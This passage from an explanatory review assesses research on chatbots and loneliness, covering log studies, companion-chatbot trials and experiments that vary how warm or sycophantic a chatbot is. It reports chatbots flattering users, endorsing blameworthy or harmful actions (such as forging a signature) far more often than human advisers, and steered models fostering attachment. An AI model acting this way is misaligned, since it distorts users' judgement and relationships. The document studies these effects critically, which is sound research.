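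Logs are the best evidence of what chatbots do and how often. They can reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, which a trial with a few hundred people would probably miss. They also record what people type when no researcher has set them a task. But they contain little about what happens after someone closes the app. A log could show that a chatbot told the man to drop Mira, and perhaps that he thanked it, but not whether he did so or regretted it a year later.

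Users sometimes return to a chatbot and report what they did. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships because of it. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not reflect their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. But some of these cases may be misclassified, because an automated grader with only the user's account cannot always determine which beliefs are false.

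Logs also don't show what users would have done without the chatbot. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional, but Anthropic could not tell whom users would have asked if Claude had not been available. A biased answer does more harm if it replaces a conversation with a sensible relative than if the user would otherwise have talked to no one. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance, which would help if those who followed bad advice were as willing to talk about it as everyone else.

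## Experiments on whether companion chatbots relieve loneliness

Unlike researchers who study conversation logs, researchers running a trial can ask people how lonely they feel after using a chatbot. If the researchers also choose at random who talks to a chatbot, the groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference is probably due to what each group was told to do. In short trials of this kind, people felt less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. Trials lasting two to four weeks have not found a clear lasting benefit.

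### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had online workers spend 15 minutes chatting with Jessie (an early version of the companion in the goodbye experiment), chatting with another participant, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without devices or pets. Before and afterwards, all participants rated three statements from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, such as "I feel left out", from 0 to 100.

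| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell significantly in all three groups that had a conversation, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The drop in the YouTube group was not quite statistically significant. The chatbot also reduced loneliness more than participants had predicted.

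The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the chatbot as on a par with a person, but groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a moderate difference between them. The person was also a stranger doing a paid task, so the result does not show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

The weakest evidence comes from the group that believed the chatbot was a person. The researchers told everyone in this group that they would talk to a human, then excluded the 63% who did not believe it. The remaining 32 may have differed from the other groups in other ways besides this belief. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they had recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a confusing check question. The results were similar with these people included.

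### A week of daily chats

The same team then tested whether the relief would continue over a week. They asked one group to chat with Jessie for 15 minutes a day and a control group only to report their loneliness once a day. Jessie now ran on GPT-4 and could draw on earlier conversations. The chatbot group had 314 people who completed all seven days, and the control group had 362.

In the chatbot group, the average loneliness score was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. The scores after chatting were lower than the control group's, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days.

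This comparison favours the chatbot because one group answered just after a pleasant conversation and the other at an arbitrary moment. The scores before each chat are a better test of whether the relief lasted until the next day. Their average, 36.6, was no lower than the control group's typical scores, which were 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. The average includes the first day, before anyone had chatted with Jessie, but it still suggests that most of the relief had worn off by the next session.

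Loneliness also gradually declined over the week in both groups, and the gap between them did not grow. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with this decline.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), perhaps because the chatbot sessions took about 20 minutes and the control sessions only one or two. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave, which would make it look more helpful than it was. However, the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

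In an article by Schoenberger, the marketing scholar Erik Hermann calls the paper rigorous evidence that AI companions can provide "momentary relief from loneliness". That summary is fair, and the qualifier "momentary" is important.

### Why feeling heard might matter

De Freitas and colleagues thought the chatbot worked by making people feel heard, that is, understood and answered with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they had 1,381 people each chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. The first was the caring Jessie. The second was a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional response, and the third handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

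Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the formal assistant, but did not change significantly with the limited one. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, Jessie scored 71, the formal assistant 25 and the limited one 12. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of Jessie's advantage than how competent the chatbot seemed.

That analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not control whether they felt heard. An improved mood might have led someone to rate Jessie as a better listener. The versions also differed in several ways at once. Jessie had a name and appeared to be "writing", while the other two labelled every message as AI-generated.

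Some psychologists doubt that a chatbot can provide what a lonely person needs. Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that talking to a chatbot creates no meaningful connection because it does not give people the sense of being known by another person. His view is compatible with the experiment on feeling heard, since someone can feel heard for 15 minutes without feeling known. That experiment also had no human listener for comparison, so a friend might have scored well above the chatbot's 71.

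Asking people about loneliness beforehand might have produced the effect by hinting at the study's purpose. To test this, the team ran another experiment in which they asked 713 people about their loneliness only after they had used either Jessie or the limited chatbot. The Jessie group scored 11 points lower on loneliness, so the effect did not depend on the earlier questions. But part of that gap could reflect irritation with the limited chatbot, which refused to discuss almost anything.

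### A supportive chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether daily chats would reduce loneliness over a longer period. They recruited 296 first-semester students, since many people at that stage have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15.

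Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups (404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Only the fall among those who texted a student was statistically significant. Students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but this did not lead to lower loneliness two weeks later.

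Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to listen actively, validate feelings and be a positive, supportive friend. It expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students exchanged about as many messages with it as with each other, eight to ten a day. So neither a lack of empathy nor a lack of conversation can easily explain why it did worse.

The researchers suspect that people also need to give support. Students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, perhaps because Sam had no exams or homesickness of its own. The researchers' explanation fits De Freitas's argument that people want to give care as well as receive it, but they did not vary how much support people could give, so it is untested. If it is right, a chatbot that pretended to need comfort might relieve loneliness better.

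De Freitas raises two objections to the comparison. The student pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, which could have built trust that a chatbot had no chance to build. It is also unclear whether Sam retained any memory of earlier sessions.

A fellow student can also become a friend, or invite the participant to a study group or campus event. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the people with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. This makes the trial a poor test of whether typed words are more comforting from a person than from a machine. It is more useful for a university deciding whether to offer new students a chatbot or introduce them to each other.

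### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika, a commercial companion app. They enrolled 183 adults through a website for research volunteers and assigned them either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Guingrich checked screenshots to confirm that participants had done their daily task. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the word game group.

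Participants completed the full 20-item UCLA scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Loneliness did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did a broader measure of satisfaction with friends, family and community.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. In the week-long trial, loneliness fell by 0.2 standard deviations after each chat. By a standard calculation, a trial with groups of this size would detect a difference that large only about a quarter of the time.

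The groups did differ on one measure, a five-point scale of wanting or needing company, support or someone to talk to. Replika users scored about half a point higher on days 7 and 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, which sounds healthy. But the questions did not specify human company, and a person might want company more because the chatbot had failed to provide it.

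The trial also tested part of the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which predicts that lonely people will be quicker to see a mind in a machine. Loneliness on day 1 did not predict how humanlike people later found Replika (a correlation of 0.03), but wanting company that day did (0.40). A person can feel chronically lonely without wanting to talk to anyone, so the two measures may capture different things. Users' current wish for company may therefore predict who will bond with a chatbot better than a general loneliness score does.

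People who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to think it had helped their social lives, but they did not score significantly better or worse on the broader social measure. Users' own reports of whether a companion has helped them could therefore be more positive than measures of their friendships and daily lives.

Few participants kept using the chatbot after the trial. Of the 65 Replika users who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% had continued for at least a few days, and six were still chatting with it. Among the word-game players who answered, 62% had continued for at least a few days. Very few people in Li's trial kept using the chatbot voluntarily either. Most people who try a companion app at a researcher's request do not seem to become dependent on it, though a small minority could. These results are weak evidence about people who seek out a companion app themselves.

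### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the largest of these trials alongside their study of emotional use in ChatGPT logs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about anything, set personal topics or set impersonal topics. All nine groups used a chatbot.

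The team measured loneliness with the eight-item UCLA scale, averaging the items into a score from 1 to 4. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so, as the researchers point out, holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Loneliness can fall without a chatbot, as it did in the control group of De Freitas's week-long trial.

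The version dated March 2025 reported that, after adjusting for how long people chatted, users of either voice were slightly less lonely than text users (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03) and scored lower on emotional dependence. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those given open-ended chat, but less dependent. The differences in loneliness were statistically significant but too small for most people to notice.

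In a later abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, however, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. People who cite the trial as evidence that voice relieves loneliness are relying on a finding the researchers no longer report.

The abstract does not explain the change, but the earlier analysis had a weakness in that it compared people who chatted for equally long. Voice made people chat for longer, with averages of 4.4 minutes a day for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Someone who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the expressive-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. If keen users tend to be lonelier for other reasons, this comparison would make text look worse than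 it was.

### Why the link with heavy use is hard to interpret

The best-known result from this trial is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to end up lonelier, spend less time with other people, and show more emotional dependence and problematic use. This finding appears in both the March version and the later abstract. It does not prove that heavy use causes harm, though readers can easily think it does because the trial was randomised.

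The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to chat beyond the required five minutes. A woman who chats for 20 minutes a day may see her friends less as a result. Or she may chat that long because her friends are away, or because she has lost her job and has more free time and fewer people to talk to.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study, which helps to rule out the possibility that heavy users were already lonelier. But this doesn't account for changes during the study. If a participant's flatmate moved out in the second week, she might become lonelier and use ChatGPT more, even if her loneliness was typical at the start. Measuring loneliness more often would help to show which change came first, though another event could still have caused both.

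In the week-long trial of Jessie, by contrast, people who sent more messages had slightly larger falls in loneliness from before a chat to after it. This result has the same flaw, because people who were enjoying the conversation may have sent more messages. The two findings are compatible, since this one concerns relief within a session and the other concerns loneliness after a month.

Participants randomly assigned to the expressive voice used the chatbot about 40% longer each day than those assigned to text, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in the later analysis. This is a little evidence that longer use does no serious harm. However, the increase was less than two minutes a day, and the voice could have had benefits of its own that hid any harm.

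To test the effects of heavy use properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of chatting, such as five minutes or an hour a day. Year-long surveys can follow heavy users for longer, but they do not assign how much people chat. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day, far below the average of 80 minutes or more that Character.AI has reported for its users.

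### How the comparison changes the answer

Much of the disagreement between these trials comes from what the researchers compared the chatbot with. In the 15-minute experiment, the clearest example, the chatbot's advantage was 11.7 points over doing nothing and 3.7 over watching YouTube, but it did 0.4 points worse than talking to another participant. About two-fifths of the advantage over doing nothing came from the group that did nothing becoming lonelier as they sat without a phone or company.

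A comparison with doing nothing shows whether using a chatbot is better than sitting idle for fifteen minutes. Journals and games are tougher comparisons because they also give people a daily routine and may relieve some loneliness themselves. Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika did not clearly do better than an enjoyable puzzle, which leaves open whether it has some effect. A comparison with a person is the hardest for a chatbot to win, especially if the participant could meet that person again.

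The choice of comparison does not explain all the differences between studies. In his later paper, De Freitas reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did, whereas Li and colleagues found the two equal. The most likely reason is that De Freitas's team usually measured loneliness minutes after a chat, while Li's measured it after two weeks. A chatbot could easily make people feel less lonely right after a chat without changing how lonely they feel two weeks later.

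The most important comparison depends on what someone would do without the chatbot. If the man in the earlier example would otherwise watch videos on the evening Mira cancels dinner, a chatbot could help a little. If he would otherwise text a new colleague, the chatbot could keep him from starting a friendship. A trial that assigns everyone a ten-minute task cannot show which of these activities a chatbot usually replaces in ordinary life.

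### The missing lonely users

None of these four trials selected severely lonely people. De Freitas and colleagues recruited online workers whose average scores were mostly between 30 and 45 out of 100. Li's team chose new students because they were at risk of loneliness, but Petrova reports that the average student rarely felt very isolated. Guingrich and Graziano recruited by gender, but they identified 31 Replika users as more vulnerable, based on loneliness, mental health and other measures. These users reported no greater effects on their social lives than the other 47, though a comparison of so few people could have missed a substantial difference.

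Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial started with an average loneliness score of 2.2 out of 4. The spread of scores suggests that the trial included a fairly large group of lonely people, with roughly 150 averaging above 3. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how the lonely ones would have fared without it. 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

People who choose companion apps may differ from other chatbot users. De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of about 14,000 Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. This fits the idea that lonely people value these products more, though lonely users who were disappointed may have left without writing a review.

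Very lonely people might benefit more than these participants did, because they have more loneliness to relieve and fewer alternatives. Dunn suggests that companions could be valuable for isolated older people, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do (UBC News). Very lonely people might also be more likely to become dependent, for the same reasons. A trial of them would need a comparison group even more than these trials did, because people who join a study when they are especially lonely often improve somewhat without help.

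## Experiments that vary how warm or flattering the chatbot is

To find out whether a chatbot's manner makes a difference, researchers have to give everyone a chatbot and change only how it behaves. A trial that compares a chatbot with a journal or a word game cannot separate the effect of its manner from the effect of using a chatbot at all. In three recent sets of experiments that changed only the chatbot's behavior, people preferred the more affirming version, but the evidence that it left them worse off is much weaker.

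### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a bond with its user. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

A language model processes text in layers, and its internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in those numbers, so pushing the numbers that way strengthens the trait. To find the direction for relationship-seeking, the team used about 16,000 pairs of example replies written by AI models. One reply in each pair invited a personal bond and the other avoided it. The team then adjusted a list of numbers, $v$, until adding it to one layer made the first kind of reply more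 likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The steered activity in that layer is

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $h$ is the normal activity and $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1 it is warm and chatty, expresses simulated emotions and claims to have had experiences of its own. At −1 it is cold and formal.

Written instructions can also change a chatbot's style, but users can override them during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through, chatbots that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered chatbot.

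To check that the doses worked, a calibration study had 297 people rate conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Their ratings rose linearly with the dose. The replies stayed coherent at doses between −1 and +1, so the main trials used only that range.

However, the more relationship-seeking versions of the model were also more sycophantic. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so the trials cannot separate the effects of relationship-seeking from those of sycophancy.

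### A month of conversations at five doses

Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 UK adults in the main trial, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered a survey about a month later.

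The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (the two positive doses) with the formal ones (the two negative doses). The first six outcomes use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus formal |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
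| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, the highest dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time. The typical 2025 model matched their chatbot at a dose of about +0.27, so commercial models were approaching the level that produced the strongest bonds.

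After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had grown tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and liked the formal ones more than they had at first.

Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, as happens in addiction. But most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, which may have made them sadder even if they had not become more attached to it.

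The team also tested attachment through behaviour, by telling participants at the end that the servers would be shut down and offering them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. 44% did, although it took time and earned no extra pay. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a single-session study, but the team had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Goodbyes were most common at moderate doses but also fairly common at the coldest one, so relationship-seeking and formal versions did not differ significantly overall. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness.

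Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking for the chatbot fell over the month while their sadness rose. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a formal one. The estimate rose to one more for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotions with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who debated policy with a formal one. This definition of dependency is loose enough to include someone whose liking slipped slightly and who felt a little sad in the last week, even if they stopped thinking about the chatbot a day later.

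### No clear effect on health

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on psychological health. The team combined standard questionnaires into an emotional health score, based mainly on depression, anxiety and well-being, and a social health score, based on loneliness and social contacts. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on social health ran from −0.02 to +0.10 standard deviations. Compared with a formal chatbot, a relationship-seeking one is therefore unlikely to have done more than trivial harm to the average participant's social health over the month.

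This is some of the best evidence against the fourth link in the hypothesis, at least for ordinary adults who chat for ten minutes a day. However, the social score combines loneliness with social isolation. If a warm chatbot made people feel less lonely but also led them to see their friends less, the two changes could cancel out in the score.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated policy. A comparison with the single-session study suggests the debates helped a little and the emotional conversations made no difference.

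Participants felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a formal one, but this benefit also shrank over the month. Giving the chatbot a memory had little effect on most outcomes, perhaps because a warm manner already made it seem personal. People rated relationship-seeking chatbots as more personalised even when the chatbots had no memory.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

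In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied whether a chatbot approved of what the user had done. Cheng decided to study the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to write break-up texts (Stanford, 2026).

The team first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions. They calculated

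$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that endorse the action}}{\text{replies that endorse it} + \text{replies that object}}$$

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was on average 48% higher, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%.

The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had blamed the writer. In one example, reported by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human commenter explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

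On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases, but a model that picked one of the two verdicts at random would do so about 50% of the time. Their verdicts on posts where the community had cleared the writer are also needed to show that the models were biased towards the user, and not just poor judges.

The third test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly objected to the action, and 47% of those were endorsements. The typical model gave only about 1,400 such replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. The team reports that models still endorsed actions much more often than humans did under other ways of counting the ambiguous replies.

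In a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the human baseline. Meng argued that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people advise each other in real life, where they also flatter. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues defended comparing chatbots with neutral outsiders because many users expect a chatbot to be one. They also reported similar results with judgements from paid crowdworkers, but accepted that close friends might respond differently. This dispute affects the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but not the experiments on what flattery does to users.

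### Apologies after approval or disapproval

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much approving replies changed these 1-to-7 ratings compared with disapproving ones.

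| Experiment | People | Belief they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, presumably because they already had firm opinions about them. Half of the participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

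In the first experiment, some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine, but this difference in warmth alone did not significantly change how right people felt or whether they would make amends. In the second, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it without weakening its influence. Labelling replies as AI-generated would therefore do little to protect users from bad advice.

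People preferred the approving chatbot even though it affected their judgement. In the live chat they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues criticise research on sycophancy for neglecting how people perceive it. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants for their impressions, people described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so many probably did not notice its bias.

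The biggest weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. According to an earlier version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. People may also have preferred the first chatbot because the second one criticized them.

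Apologising is also not always better. The public had already judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen real conflicts that were ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The concern is reasonable, but a later team that included Cheng found a way to build a neutral version.

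### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The team includes the researchers who found that training a chatbot for warmth made it less accurate. The studies used GPT-4o to create a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed the user's views and a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Another step removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Two of the studies added a third chatbot that challenged the user.

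In the first study, 228 people said what kinds of support they wanted. They valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but had no clear preference about where practical advice came from. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one was no better at giving information, but it scored higher for emotional support and validation (by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations), the kinds of support that people in the first study preferred to get from someone close to them.

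In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). A similar reaction might make the man in the earlier example less inclined to talk to Mira about the cancelled dinners. But the participants only predicted how the conversation would go, and the researchers did not check whether it took place or how hard it was.

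In the fourth study, a three-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery can do more harm in these conversations than in everyday chat.

Most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

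Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised people's standards for feeling understood. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. This analysis, like the analysis of feeling heard in the loneliness trials, is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

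Several other results showed no effect. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others, and felt about as well understood by them, as people in the neutral group did. They did not become significantly less humble about their opinions or more inclined to rate themselves above average. Three of the trial's four main outcomes showed no significant difference. Social satisfaction was not a main outcome, although the team had planned in advance to examine it. The reported difference in satisfaction is between users of two chatbots, so it does not show whether people would have been happier using neither.

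The team also tested, in a study of 1,099 people, whether sycophancy made users think worse of the people they were in conflict with. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving chatbot. However, the questions differed between the two studies, and if users took the neutral replies as mild approval, both groups could have become equally biased.

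### Do people prefer the version that serves them worse?

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They could have chosen the neutral chatbot, so they were not just avoiding criticism.

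People who chose the sycophantic chatbot often said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to value its objectivity. A large minority turned down the sycophantic chatbot, so a company that offered only that style would not suit them.

Each of these conversations lasted three rounds. Developers often collect ratings from similarly brief exchanges, and the month-long steering trial suggests that such ratings exaggerate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot later. A company that tested its chatbots over a month would have less reason to choose the warmest one. But it might still choose a moderately warm one, because people in that trial became more interested in AI companionship even as their enjoyment declined.

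None of the three teams measured whether people came back to a chatbot when they were free to stop. They asked people about their intentions or paid them to complete a set number of sessions. OpenAI's internal comparison is better evidence of what users do. In it, people returned more often to a version that the company's staff considered too flattering.

It is less certain that the preferred version serves people worse. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one slightly reduced users' satisfaction with other people and had no detectable effect on their emotional well-being. The larger effects on apologies come from the comparison with a chatbot that criticised everyone. Meng also warns that less sycophantic chatbots could seem less empathetic, which might put off people who benefit from them.

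### Lonely participants

These experiments provide little support for the hypothesis that lonely people reward flattery more than others do, or suffer more from it. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in how people with weaker social networks responded on any main outcome. Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across demographic groups and personality types, and concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible.

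A weak social network is closer to social isolation than to loneliness, though. The effects in the three-week trial were so small that detecting them required hundreds of people in each group, and differences between isolated and well-connected people would be even harder to find. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness before their trial began, but their main analyses did not test whether lonelier people became more attached. Testing this in their data, which cover nearly 2,000 participants, could give a better answer than any of the studies so far.

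Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports worse outcomes among vulnerable users, but the study it describes was not an experiment.

### How long the effects last

A single conversation seems to have little lasting effect. In the single-session study, people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than those who talked to a formal one. Cheng and colleagues measured effects only immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the participants who felt sure they were right still felt that way a week later.

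Repeated use has a clearer effect, but the effect does not always grow over time. In the three-week trial, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then stayed about the same. People in that trial felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations, but in the month-long steering trial this feeling declined. One possible reason for the difference is that half the people in the steering trial were debating government policy, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to show that it understands someone.

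Both longer trials took their last measurements when the conversations ended. A survey a month later could show whether participants who were sad to lose the chatbot soon forgot it or replaced it with another, such as Replika.

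## Surveys that follow users' loneliness and well-being

The trials described so far lasted a month at most, and most participants used a chatbot only because researchers asked them to. Surveys can follow people for a year and include those who sought out a chatbot themselves, but researchers do not control who uses one.

### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions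 as well as seeking company.

Repeating a survey helps to show which came first, because researchers can predict each answer from the same person's earlier answers. If $L_t$ is someone's loneliness in survey $t$ and $C_t$ is their chatbot use, a simple version of the method is

$$L_{t+1} = aL_t + bC_t \qquad\qquad C_{t+1} = cC_t + dL_t$$

If $b$ is positive, then among people who are equally lonely now, those who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier at the next survey. If $d$ is positive, then among people who use chatbots equally now, the lonelier ones tend to use them more at the next survey. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other.

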